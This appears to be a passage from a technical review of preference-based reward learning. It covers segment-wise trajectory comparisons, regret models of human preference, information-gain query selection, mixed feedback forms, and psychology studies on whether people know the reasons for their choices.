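In a segment-by-segment comparison, a program cuts two trajectories into matching segments and the user picks the better one in each pair. Unlike in segment marking, where the user judges a single drive, the user sees what else the car could have done. Patel (2019) tested this method on simulated driving in *Active Preference Learning Using Trajectory Segmentation*, a master's thesis at McGill University. The thesis is a direct test of cutting because it changes little in the pairwise method of Sadigh and colleagues except the question users answer.

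Patel describes an example in which two cars merge into a lane. The first drives well most of the way, while the second stays too close to the edge of the road but merges more safely. A user might prefer the second drive because of the merge, and the learner could then learn to favor driving near the edge as well. If the program cuts both drives into three segments, the user can choose the second car for the merge and the first car for the other two segments.

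### Where to cut

Patel's program uses a rule from earlier work on analysing movement data to divide each trajectory into segments. The rule limits how much an attribute, such as speed, heading or curvature, may vary within a segment. For example, the program can start a new segment when the car's heading changes faster than a threshold. This tends to separate a lane change from the straight driving around it, so the segments match manoeuvres that users recognise.

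Both drives need the same number of segments, so the program takes the cuts from whichever drive has more segments and applies them to the other. If one car changes lane two seconds later than the other, a cut that isolates the first lane change may fall in the middle of the second. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) matches trajectories by progress instead. When a person takes over from a robot, its method resamples the person's correction and the robot's planned motion to 30 points each, so that halfway through one lines up with halfway through the other. This handles trajectories of different durations, but it would still fail to align a lane change early in one drive with a lane change late in another.

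### Turning the answers into weights

If there are K segments, the user gives K answers, and the learner multiplies their probabilities:

new belief(w) ∝ old belief(w) · P(answer 1, given w) · … · P(answer K, given w)

The probability for each segment comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, applied only to that segment's features. All segments share the same weights, so the learner can use an answer about speed in one segment to estimate how much speed matters in the others.

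As with feature queries, treating the answers as independent can count the same information more than once. For example, if a near miss in the second segment makes a user dislike the whole drive, that one reaction may affect every answer.

Patel also tested a variant that needs only one answer per pair. The program estimates how informative each segment would be about the weights and asks the user only about the most informative one. However, it first generates the two drives as if the user would compare them whole. Patel calls this a limitation, since the program could do better by looking for pairs that contain a very informative segment.

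### Results on overtaking and roundabouts

Patel measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights, on a scale where the learner starts at 0 and a perfect match is 1. In the overtaking task, the reward function had five features, including speed and distance to the other car. Both segment methods approached the true weights in fewer rounds than choices between whole drives did.

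The version with an answer for every segment needed three answers per round instead of one, which may be the only reason it learned faster. The one-segment variant is better evidence that cutting trajectories into segments helps, because it learned faster than ordinary pairwise choice with the same number of answers.

On the roundabout, all three methods performed about equally. Patel suggests that the segments may have added no information about the user's choice, or that the rule may have made no cuts. A car going round a roundabout ideally holds its steering steady, so its heading changes at a constant rate and the rule makes no cuts. The user is then comparing whole drives. A designer should try the cutting rule on sample trajectories from each task before collecting answers, and switch to another attribute if the rule rarely makes a cut.

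These results come from simulated preferences in two tasks, and the thesis shows learning curves without statistical tests. The results don't show how quickly or reliably people can compare segments.

An earlier master's thesis, *Segmented active reward learning* (Olsthoorn, 2017), gives more detailed numbers, but for scoring segments instead of comparing them. A simulated robot arm learned to pass through a point in space and, in a harder version, to also follow a flat plane at the end of its movement. The program cut each eight-second trajectory into four equal parts and learned a separate reward model for each. A simulated user scored either whole trajectories or single segments.

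On the simple task, scoring whole trajectories worked better than scoring segments. The arm missed the point by 1.5 cm on average after about 21 scores of whole trajectories, compared with 2.3 cm after about 40 scores of segments. On the harder task, scoring segments reduced the average miss from 4.2 cm to 2.0 cm, but the arm followed the plane less accurately. Scoring segments also took about 52 scores instead of 45, but each score covered only a quarter of a trajectory, so a person would have had much less to look at.

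Most of the extra scores went into starting the four reward models, which needed 32 scores, compared with eight for the single model. After that, the segment method needed fewer scores on both tasks. Patel's method doesn't need these extra starting scores because all the segments share one set of weights. When Olsthoorn personally scored the harder task, in one run per method, scoring whole trajectories gave better results on both the point and the plane.

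### When cutting helps and when it hurts

Suppose two drives each consist of a straight and a bend. Car A is 2 units faster on the straight, car B corners 2 units harder, and they are otherwise equal. The table shows the expected information gain with β = 1, treating the possible weights in each row as equally likely.

| Possible weights (speed, hard cornering) | Choice between whole drives | One answer for each segment |
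|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | 0 bits | 0.69 bits |
| (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or (0, 1) | 0.32 bits | 0.165 bits |

In the first row, the passenger may either enjoy exciting driving or hate it. Either kind of passenger would like or dislike A's speed and B's cornering equally, and so would choose between the whole drives at random. The learner would get no information from that choice. If asked about each segment instead, a passenger who enjoys excitement picks A on the straight and B in the bend, each with 88% probability. A passenger who hates it picks B on the straight and A in the bend with the same probability.

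In the second row, the learner knows that the passenger doesn't dislike either feature, but not how much each one matters. To choose between whole drives, the passenger has to trade speed against cornering, and the probability of choosing A is 88%, 50% or 12% depending on the weights. The segment questions don't involve this trade-off, so a passenger who likes both features at least a little and makes no mistakes will always answer A for the straight and B for the bend. With error-prone passengers, the learner gains a little information from how often they make mistakes, but two segment answers still give only about half as much information as one whole choice.

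Asking about one segment, as in Patel's variant, gives 0.47 bits in the first case but only 0.09 in the second. The program could do better in the second case by treating the whole drive as another candidate question and asking the most informative one. Alternatively, it could ask for both the segment answers and an overall choice, which would give 0.42 bits in the second case if all three answers are independent.

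Olsthoorn found a similar problem with scores. If a user scores one segment from 1 to 100 and another from 1 to 5, the robot concentrates on the first, even if both matter equally. Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't use a scale, but the user still has to specify somewhere how much of one thing they would give up for another.

Cutting can also waste answers when the driving stays the same throughout. Suppose A is 1 unit faster than B in each of three segments, and the learner only needs to find out whether the weight on speed is 1 or −1. One choice between the whole drives gives 0.72 bits of information, while three segment answers together give 0.39. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people make more mistakes when the difference is small, and cutting turns one large difference into three small ones. This is a reason to cut where the driving changes, as Patel does, instead of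 at regular intervals.

### Why short segments are hard to judge

All these calculations assume that people judge a segment by its partial return, the reward inside the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where the segment leads. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. In the other, a car that is about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no damage, but most people would probably prefer the second.

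They propose judging a segment by its regret, meaning how much worse it is than the best possible driving from the same starting point. When actions have predictable results, this is:

segment regret = best reward available at the start − (reward inside the segment + best reward available at the end)

The calculation resembles the regret used to evaluate a learned reward function, but here it applies to a single clip. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving game in which each move loses 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose a car starts five moves from the goal, so the most it can still score is 45. One three-move segment goes straight towards the goal, and another detours to collect two coins.

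| Segment | Reward inside | Best reward available at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the goal, ending two moves away | −3 | 48 | 0 |
| Detour for two coins, ending six moves away | −1 | 44 | 2 |

With β = 1, a user who judges by partial return chooses the detour 88% of the time, while a user who judges by regret chooses the direct route 88% of the time. If the learner assumes the wrong kind of user, it will draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible answer.

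Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a grid-based driving task and found that regret predicted those preferences better than partial return did. Reward functions learned with the regret formula also produced better behaviour. *SP3O* (2026) points out that people may prefer one of two segments with the same partial return because it ends in a better place. Its preference model lies between partial return and regret.

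People may also notice things that the reward function leaves out. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments with the total true reward shown above each clip. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most preferred the segment with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. The paper gives no count, so it is unclear how often this happens.

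These differences matter more when a drive is cut into segments. If two whole trajectories share the same start and end states and have predictable transitions, partial return and regret rank them the same way. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses whole trajectories when it simulates human choices, even though this makes credit assignment harder. In Patel's comparisons, the cars may already be in different positions when the second segment begins. If a mistake in the first segment leaves A about to hit a lorry and A brakes hard in the second, a user could call the braking bad because it is unpleasant or good because it was the best option left.

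Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, also object that partial trajectories make choices more ambiguous. Their users score whole episodes, usually 300 steps long, from 0 to 10. When a program gave the answers, this method matched or beat one that compared pairs of 50-step clips, even though the pairwise method received more than three times as many answers. But three pairs of clips also contain 300 steps, so scoring whole episodes needs fewer answers but not necessarily less viewing time.

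Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways designers can try to get users to judge segments as the learner assumes. Showing people the partial return or regret of each segment brought their choices close to the intended formula, but designers can't do this in practice because it requires knowing the true reward function. Training people to follow one of the formulas also worked well, but when people had to apply that training to a new task, their choices no longer followed one of the formulas, possibly because the process was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question required the least effort from users, but its effects were significant only for some formulas in some settings.

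A designer could instead use the regret formula in the learner. This needs more computation, because the program must calculate the best possible future reward under every set of weights it considers. It also assumes that users can recognise good driving decisions, which is less likely when they have little experience of the task. ARC requires the same ability of users, because it defines a good action by its long-run value.

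### How many segments to use

The mathematical results of Du and colleagues, and their extension to linear reward functions, apply to scoring the segments of one trajectory, not to comparing two trajectories. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts, the worst-case regret is exp(H · r / 2m) · √(K · m), where m is again the number of segments. As m increases, the first factor falls and the second rises, so beyond some number of segments, further cutting increases the worst-case regret.

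More segments reduce the exponential part but increase the square root, so adding segments eventually stops helping. The table applies the formula to trajectories of eight steps with rewards of up to 1 per step. It gives the average regret per trajectory as a percentage of the regret without cuts.

| Segments per trajectory | Same number of trajectories | Same number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
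| 2 | 19% | 27% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% |
| 8 | 9% | 24% |

Going from four segments to eight doubles the number of answers but barely reduces the regret. If the user will only give a fixed number of answers, four segments are best, because using more segments leaves the learner with too few trajectories. In general, this formula gives the best results for segments whose largest possible total reward is about 2. These are worst-case figures that leave out constant factors, so they are only a rough guide for a particular task.

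Liu and colleagues show that if the user instead gives each segment a number, the best achievable regret over K trajectories of H steps is proportional to d · √(H · K), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. This rate doesn't depend on the number of segments, probably because cutting a trajectory divides both the total reward and the random error in the scores among the segments without reducing the overall error. When the program also has to learn how its actions change the world, the upper limit on regret gains extra terms, but cutting still helps a great deal with thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback and little with numerical scores.

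There is probably less reason to cut trajectories into segments for comparisons than for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up hardly distinguishes uncut drives with total rewards of 8 and 6, but in a pairwise choice the user would pick the better drive 88% of the time, because only the difference of 2 matters. A choice becomes uninformative in this way only when one drive is much better than the other under every plausible set of weights, and the learner can avoid showing such pairs.

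## Choosing which question to ask next

Before each question, the learner chooses which trajectories to show and what to ask about them. It can make both choices with a single calculation of expected information gain, which applies to any question with a known set of possible answers.

### How much an answer can tell the learner

The number of possible answers limits how much information a question can provide. The limit is 1 bit for a pairwise choice and 2.8 bits for naming one of seven features. Labelling each of eight steps as good or bad allows 256 patterns, so its limit is 8 bits.

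The figure for labelling assumes that every pattern is equally likely. Cui and Niekum's tests averaged about two cuts. With exactly two, only 42 patterns are possible, which lowers the limit to 5.4 bits.

Mistakes and predictable answers lower these figures further. Suppose a user cares about only one of seven features, with a weight of 1, and two drives differ by 2 units on every feature. If the rationality parameter for feature answers, β′, is 1, the user names the right feature only 55% of the time, and the answer gives 0.66 bits of information. If β′ is 3.8, the average in Basu and colleagues' pilot, the user is right more than 99% of the time, and the answer gives 2.77 bits.

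### Pairs that are too similar to judge

Many learners have selected pairs by volume removal, the rule that Basu and colleagues used to rule out as many candidate weights as possible. For a pairwise choice, the score is:

volume removal = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

Here p is the learner's overall probability that the user will choose A. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 0.5. But p can be 0.5 either because different weights lead to different choices or because the two trajectories are so alike that every user would have to guess. The table shows the difference between these two cases for the three weightings in the running example, with β = 1.

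| A's lead on clearance and speed | Chance of choosing A | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (original pair) | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.02 bits |
| 2 and −1 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.20 bits |
| 2 and −2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 bits |
| 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.005 bits |
| 0 and 0 (identical drives) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical trajectories always gets the highest possible volume removal score. Their example is a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, which asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. Volume removal had worked reasonably well in earlier studies only because the search for the best pair usually got stuck on another pair before finding this useless optimum.

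Information gain avoids this problem by subtracting the user's uncertainty about the answer, so a pair of identical trajectories gets the lowest possible score. It takes about as long to compute as volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks with 100 random reward functions, using questions chosen from 500,000 candidate pairs. Learning was faster with information gain on every task, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

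The researchers then tested both rules with 15 people in simulations and 12 with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions selected by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had selected them. People found the information gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. A fair test of a richer question should therefore compare it with pairwise choices selected by information gain.

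The rule still depends on the assumed β. If the learner assumed β = 20 in the running example, it would score the pair with leads of 0.2 and −0.2 at 0.58 bits instead of 0.005, and would again select questions about differences people can hardly see.

A designer who only needs good driving may not need accurate weights. *APReL*, a software library by Bıyık and colleagues, includes a rule that suits this designer. It selects pairs for which mistaking one plausible set of weights for another would cause high regret. The library can also prepare several questions at once so that the user doesn't have to wait between them. Taking the highest-scoring pairs would produce near-duplicates, so the library removes similar pairs from the batch.

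### Getting the reason from a better pair

On the original pair in the running example, the choice is worth 0.02 bits and the feature question 0.20. If the learner instead shows a pair on which A leads by 2 on clearance but trails by 1 on speed, the choice alone is worth 0.20 bits. The match is exact. When neither weight is negative and β and β′ are both 1, the two probabilities are:

P(user chooses A on the new pair) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2w₁ − w₂)))

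P(user names clearance on either pair) = exp(2w₁) / (exp(2w₁) + exp(w₂))

Dividing the top and bottom of the second formula by exp(2w₁) gives the first. Choosing A from the new pair therefore gives the learner the same evidence as naming clearance, so a designer who can find such a pair doesn't need to ask the feature question.

Also asking the feature question about the new pair would be like showing the pair twice. Together, the two answers would give 0.35 bits if their errors were independent, and less if the user just names the feature that explains the choice. The feature answer would add more if people name features more reliably than they choose trajectories, as the pilot by Basu and colleagues suggested.

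A well-chosen pair is a weaker substitute for a feature query when there are many features, because the choice combines them all into one answer. For the earlier user who cares about one feature in seven, if A is ahead on four features and behind on three, the choice gives 0.46 bits with β = 1, compared with 0.66 for the feature answer. Even if the user makes no mistakes, the learner needs up to three well-chosen pairs to find the feature that one feature answer would identify.

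The learner also has to find drives that vary one feature while holding others fixed. This may not be possible. A faster car usually gets closer to the car ahead, for example, so there may be no two drives that differ in speed but have the same clearance. Feature questions are most useful when the available drives don't separate the features.

### Including the user's time

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty, which the designer sets in bits, from each question's information gain. The learner stops asking when every remaining question's penalty exceeds its gain. They prove that this is the right time to stop, because if no single question yields more information than its penalty, no series of further questions can yield more than its total penalty. In their four simulated tasks, the rule stopped at close to the best point.

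To compare forms of question, suppose a choice takes 4 seconds and naming a feature takes another 6. A designer would need to measure the real times.

| Pair and question | Information gain | Time | Gain per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair, choice | 0.02 bits | 4 s | 0.004 bits |
| Original pair, choice and feature | 0.21 bits | 10 s | 0.021 bits |
| New pair, choice | 0.20 bits | 4 s | 0.050 bits |
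| New pair, choice and feature | 0.35 bits | 10 s | 0.035 bits |

Asking for the feature is well worth the time if only pairs like the original are available, but plain choices are better if the learner can find pairs like the new one. The figures for asking both questions together assume independent errors, so they probably overstate the value of the feature question.

Subtracting a time penalty from the gain can rank questions differently from dividing the gain by time. With a penalty of 0.02 bits per second, the choice on the new pair scores 0.12 bits and the choice with the feature question scores 0.15. Subtraction favours the longer question, but it doesn't account for the fact that the user could spend those six seconds on another pair. Gain per second works better when the user has a fixed amount of time, and the penalty is more useful as a threshold for deciding when to stop.

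### Switching between forms of feedback

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, let the learner choose among four forms of feedback: a demonstration, a correction to one trajectory, a pairwise choice, and a good-or-bad verdict on one trajectory. Their program treats every answer as a set of accepted trajectories and a set of rejected ones. A demonstration, for instance, accepts one trajectory and rejects all the others. The program can then calculate the information gain of each form in the same way and select the one with the highest score:

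score = information gain / log(cost)

The researchers set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a choice and 5 for a verdict. Taking the logarithm greatly reduces these differences. A demonstration costs four times as much as a verdict, but the program divides the demonstration's gain by a number only 1.9 times as large. With the times in seconds from the table above as costs, asking both questions on the new pair would score higher than asking for the choice alone, even though the choice alone gives more information per second. The scores also depend on the unit of cost, since a cost of 1 makes the program divide by zero and costs below 1 give negative scores. A designer should therefore use gain per second instead.

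Fitzgerald and colleagues ran INQUIRE for 20 questions on each of four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and placing toppings on a pizza. When they ignored the effort each type of question required, the program usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to pairwise choices. On a task where demonstrations were not available, it asked for corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions and then for choices. Accounting for effort made it ask for more verdicts. On average across the tasks, it learned better than programs that used only one form of feedback and than one that always began with three demonstrations. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation, because a second demonstration would have been nearly the same as the first.

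The simulated teacher always gave the best available answer, and the program assumed β = 20 for all four forms. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, points out that the consequences of a mistake depend on the form. An imperfect demonstration may still complete the task, but a mistaken verdict can give the learner the opposite of the feedback the user intended. Using one β for every form could therefore make the program ask for too many verdicts.

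Callaghan also tested a learner that could switch between the four forms in simulated pizza sessions, without considering the effort each form required. When both the learner and the simulated teacher used an ordinary weighted sum of six features, switching reached an average final reward of 0.999 after 20 questions. Demonstrations alone also reached 0.999, while pairwise choices alone reached 0.665 and verdicts alone 0.186. Demonstrations alone did at least as well as switching in eight of nine combinations of learner and teacher, though many of the differences could be chance. Switching kept the learner from using a poor form throughout, but it rarely beat the best single form.

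Eleven people later taught Callaghan's learners, answering ten questions per task. The learners did well on the pizza task, but on the landing task the learner that used the ordinary weighted sum seemed to get worse as the session went on. The study had no condition with only pairwise choices, so it can't show whether switching between forms helped people teach more efficiently.

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, also consider whether the user will answer at all. Their robot learns to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. It can ask for seven forms of feedback, including approval of an action, a correction, and a choice between two actions. The score for each form f appears to be:

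score(f) = ψ(f) · V(f) / C(f) + √(log t / (n(f) + ε))

Here ψ is the probability of getting an answer, V is the information gain when the robot last used that form, and C is the cost. The second part makes the robot try forms it has rarely used. In it, t is the current round number, n is the number of answers received in that form so far, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The paper's printed formula divides by V instead of multiplying by it. This is probably a misprint, because dividing by V would favour the least informative form and would be impossible in the first round, when V is zero.

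The probability of an answer matters when people are asked to explain their choices in words. In the study by Holk and colleagues, people explained only 61% of their choices, so this rule would multiply the expected gain from asking for an explanation by 0.61.

In four simulated tasks, Anand and Saisubramanian's method caused about as many side effects as the alternatives, or fewer. The alternatives included always asking for the form of feedback that took the least effort and always asking for the one the user was most likely to provide. The best order of the forms depended on the task. Asking for demonstrations before corrections worked better when the robot pushed a box, but the reverse order worked better when it had to avoid vases. Asking how severe each disapproved action was worked about as well as asking only for approval or disapproval. All the simulated answers were immediate and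 accurate, and the robot knew in advance how much effort each form took.

### Choosing the situation

The form of the question and the choice of pair both matter less if the situation can't reveal what the learner needs to know. If a car learns only on an empty motorway, no number of choices will show how much room it should leave for cyclists. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that some uncertainty about the weights can remain even after unlimited feedback in one environment.

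In a study of machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the true reward function selects the most instructive examples. Every error-free answer rules out some possible reward weights, and the researchers measured how many remained. With five answers of each form, demonstrations ruled out the most, because each one shows that a trajectory is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited answers, pairwise choices ruled out more than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. A choice can compare two bad drives, for instance, while a demonstration shows only what the best drive looks like. This suggests starting with demonstrations and then using choices to settle what remains, as INQUIRE usually did when it did not account for costs.

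Larian and colleagues' method first selects the environment that could rule out the most remaining weights, then adds others until the selected environments can together reveal everything the full set can. It chooses questions within those environments the same way. The researchers generated 50 environments for each of two simulated grid tasks and kept ten for testing. In the test environments, their method had zero regret on one task and almost zero on the other, while choosing questions at random led to higher regret with the same number of answers.

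When the program selected questions at random in the second task, emergency stops worked better than pairwise choices. The stops happened just before the robot entered lava, which was the most important thing to avoid, while random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava. Careful selection removed most of this advantage. The results are a best case for a real learner, which has no access to the true reward function and so can't identify the most instructive examples in advance.

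### Telling the user what is unclear

Telling the user which features are unclear can help with demonstrations as well as with pairwise choices. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, find these features by measuring how much each one varies across a user's demonstrations. If someone carrying coffee always keeps the cup upright but moves it past a laptop at very different distances, the distance may not matter, or they may not have been paying attention to it.

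The program compares the variation in each feature with its variation in simulated demonstrations that either take the feature into account or ignore it. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then names the features it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When learning from the new demonstrations, it gives more weight to the named features and relies mainly on the earlier demonstrations for the rest.

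In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after the robot named the unclear feature. The table shows how much the extra demonstrations changed the reward of the learned behaviour, as a fraction of the difference in reward between the worst and best behaviour.

| Guidance | Change in reward | Workload (out of 100) | People who preferred it |
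|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Naming the unclear feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The improvement was small, and it came mostly from telling the learner what people had been asked to concentrate on. When Merker and colleagues weighted all features equally, the change for the named-feature condition fell to −0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The robot also always named the right feature, as in Merker and colleagues' study of pairwise choices.

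The differences in workload were not significant either. Each demonstration took 15 to 17 seconds on average, so five would take about as long as 15 to 29 pairwise choices at the usual speed. Larian and colleagues compared five answers in each form without accounting for this difference in time.

Questions can also help the user understand the robot. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) describes a way to choose questions that both inform the robot and show the user what it has learned so far. In simulations and user studies, robots using this method learned as quickly as those using leading methods that chose questions only to inform the robot. Designers may therefore be able to show users what the robot has learned without asking more questions.

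### How much explanations can save in theory

In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) prove that a teacher's explanations can make a learner's number of mistakes independent of the number of features. Their learner sorts examples into categories instead of learning a reward function. When it gets one wrong, it shows the teacher an earlier example that it considered similar, and the teacher names a feature that distinguishes the two. If the learner calls a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse, the teacher can answer that a seahorse is a fish and, unlike a horse, lives in water.

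The learner adds each explanation to its rules. If the examples fall into m groups, and one feature is enough to separate any two groups from different categories, the learner makes at most m² mistakes. With ten groups, it makes at most 100 mistakes, however many features there are. If the teacher uses only k different features, the limit is k · m. In the worst case, the method makes at least (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 mistakes, so its m² limit can't be lowered by much more than half.

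In a small demonstration with 101 animals and 21 features, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. A program picked a random distinguishing feature after each mistake, and a person might have picked more useful ones.

The guarantee assumes that the teacher's explanations are always consistent with the groups. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) relaxes this assumption, and *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) extends the theory to other kinds of teacher. None of these results establishes how many pairwise choices a feature answer replaces when learning weights.

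A reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* objected that the method seems to move all the work of building the model to the user. In the animal demonstration, every condition in the final rules indeed came from the teacher. Counting mistakes therefore measures how often the learner needs help, but not how hard that help is for the teacher to provide.

The method limits this effort by asking for an explanation only after a mistake. A preference learner could similarly ask for a reason only when it mispredicts the user's choice, but it would miss some of the most useful feature questions. On the original pair in the running example, the learner assigns an 81% probability to the user choosing A. If the user chooses A, the learner would not ask for a reason, even though the feature question is worth about ten times as much as the choice.

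## Checking whether the answers can be trusted

To calculate information gain, the learner must assume how often the user will be wrong and tre
 the mistakes as random. But some mistakes repeat. A passenger who likes fast driving might name clearance every time because it sounds responsible, and each such answer would make the learner more confident in the wrong weights. Marks on a trajectory can also be consistently wrong if the user always reacts a second late.

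### Whether people know why they chose

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. A power saw outside the room made no detectable difference to students' ratings of a film, yet 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating.

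Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices with general theories about what causes such choices, not by observing their own thinking. These explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Clearance and speed usually are, but the side of the screen on which a drive appears is not.

The researchers also say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, add that position probably wasn't the direct cause of the stocking choices. If shoppers go from left to right and prefer each new pair unless it seems worse than the last, they end up with the right-most pair, and "quality" is an honest description of their rule. A published commentary on Newell and Shanks points out that identical stockings leave people with no true reason to report. That problem doesn't arise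 when people compare two drives that visibly differ.

Later experiments used options that differed. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for a reason. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% by any measure. They were as confident and detailed in explaining choices they hadn't made as in explaining their real ones. Some of their reasons fitted only the face they were handed, and others fitted only the one they had chosen. Hall (2010) found that people choosing between jams or between teas also missed at least two-thirds of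 the swaps.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with people comparing AI-written answers. Each of 50 participants chose the better of two answers, then justified the choice on a new page. In four trials per participant, that page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

The 91% isn't an error rate for ordinary feedback, because nobody swaps the options in a normal study. Wu's second page also showed only one answer, so participants had to rely on memory. But the experiments show that people can give a fluent, confident reason that has nothing to do with their choice. A designer should therefore ask for the reason immediately and keep both drives on the screen.

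Letting people skip the question helps only if they realise that they have no reason. In the face experiment, participants were about as likely to give no reason after a swap as after a real choice.

### Whether explaining changes the preference

Asking for a reason could also change what the user prefers. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about an unrelated decision. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for those who didn't explain their ratings and 0.11 for those who did.

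In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Giving reasons again moved their choices away from expert opinion, and so did rating every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler suggest that giving reasons draws attention to poor criteria, while rating every attribute makes the options seem more alike. The second effect is a particular concern for per-feature comparisons, because users also judge every feature in them.

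Agreement with experts is a doubtful measure, since a student may simply like a jam that experts dislike. The MIT Press Reader notes that most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have confused one jam with another. Five students who explained each jam right after tasting it agreed more closely with the experts, but five is too few to be conclusive. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that thinking about reasons might make a preference better informed, but argue that people often form satisfactory preferences without it.

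A designer can keep the request for a reason from influencing the current choice by recording the choice before asking. Later choices may still be affected, because users who expect to explain themselves may start picking whichever drive is easier to justify. To detect this, the designer could ask for reasons in a random half of sessions, show the same pairs in both halves, and compare the choices.

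### What people say matters and what their choices show

Market researchers often use conjoint analysis to estimate how much each feature matters to people from a series of their choices. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, used it to test whether people know how much weight they give each feature. In their first study, 191 people made 14 choices, each between three imaginary schools described by seven features, such as graduation rate. The participants then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each feature. The researchers compared these stated weights with the weights they inferred from the choices.

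The correlation between stated and inferred weights averaged 0.52. Measurement error explains part of the shortfall from 1, since even simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly reached only 0.79. Across four studies, the average correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and the stated and inferred weights predicted different choices in 16% to 21% of decisions.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found a more favourable result in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between homes or films with nine features, then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The average correlation between the reported weights and those inferred from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes.

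Cash and Oppenheimer test, for each feature, whether people who say it matters more to them than to others are right. Morris and colleagues instead test, for each person, whether the stated weights follow the same pattern as the inferred ones. The second measure is closer to what a robot with a single user needs, but it can be high simply because most people have similar priorities and know what those are.

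Morris and colleagues checked for this by paying other people to study a participant's choices and guess the weights. These observers averaged about 0.63 for the homes and 0.32 for the films, well below the people who had made the choices, so people seem to know something about their reasons that their choices don't reveal. But participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted it, including how much insight people thought they had, so a designer can't find the reliable users by asking who is good at explaining their choices.

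A weighted sum was also the best model for only 40% of participants. The rest seemed to use shortcuts, such as considering a single feature. If a user takes such a shortcut, even an accurate report of their weights may fit poorly into the usual reward function.

Stated weights are therefore a reasonable starting belief for the learner, but they shouldn't replace choices. A feature query may get better answers than these surveys did, because it asks about one difference the user has just seen instead of a general pattern over many choices. Newell and Shanks recommend that any test of self-knowledge be given this way, as soon as possible and with the same information in view. The high β′ in Basu and colleagues' pilot fits this explanation, though the pilot was small.

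### Whether moment-by-moment marks are consistent

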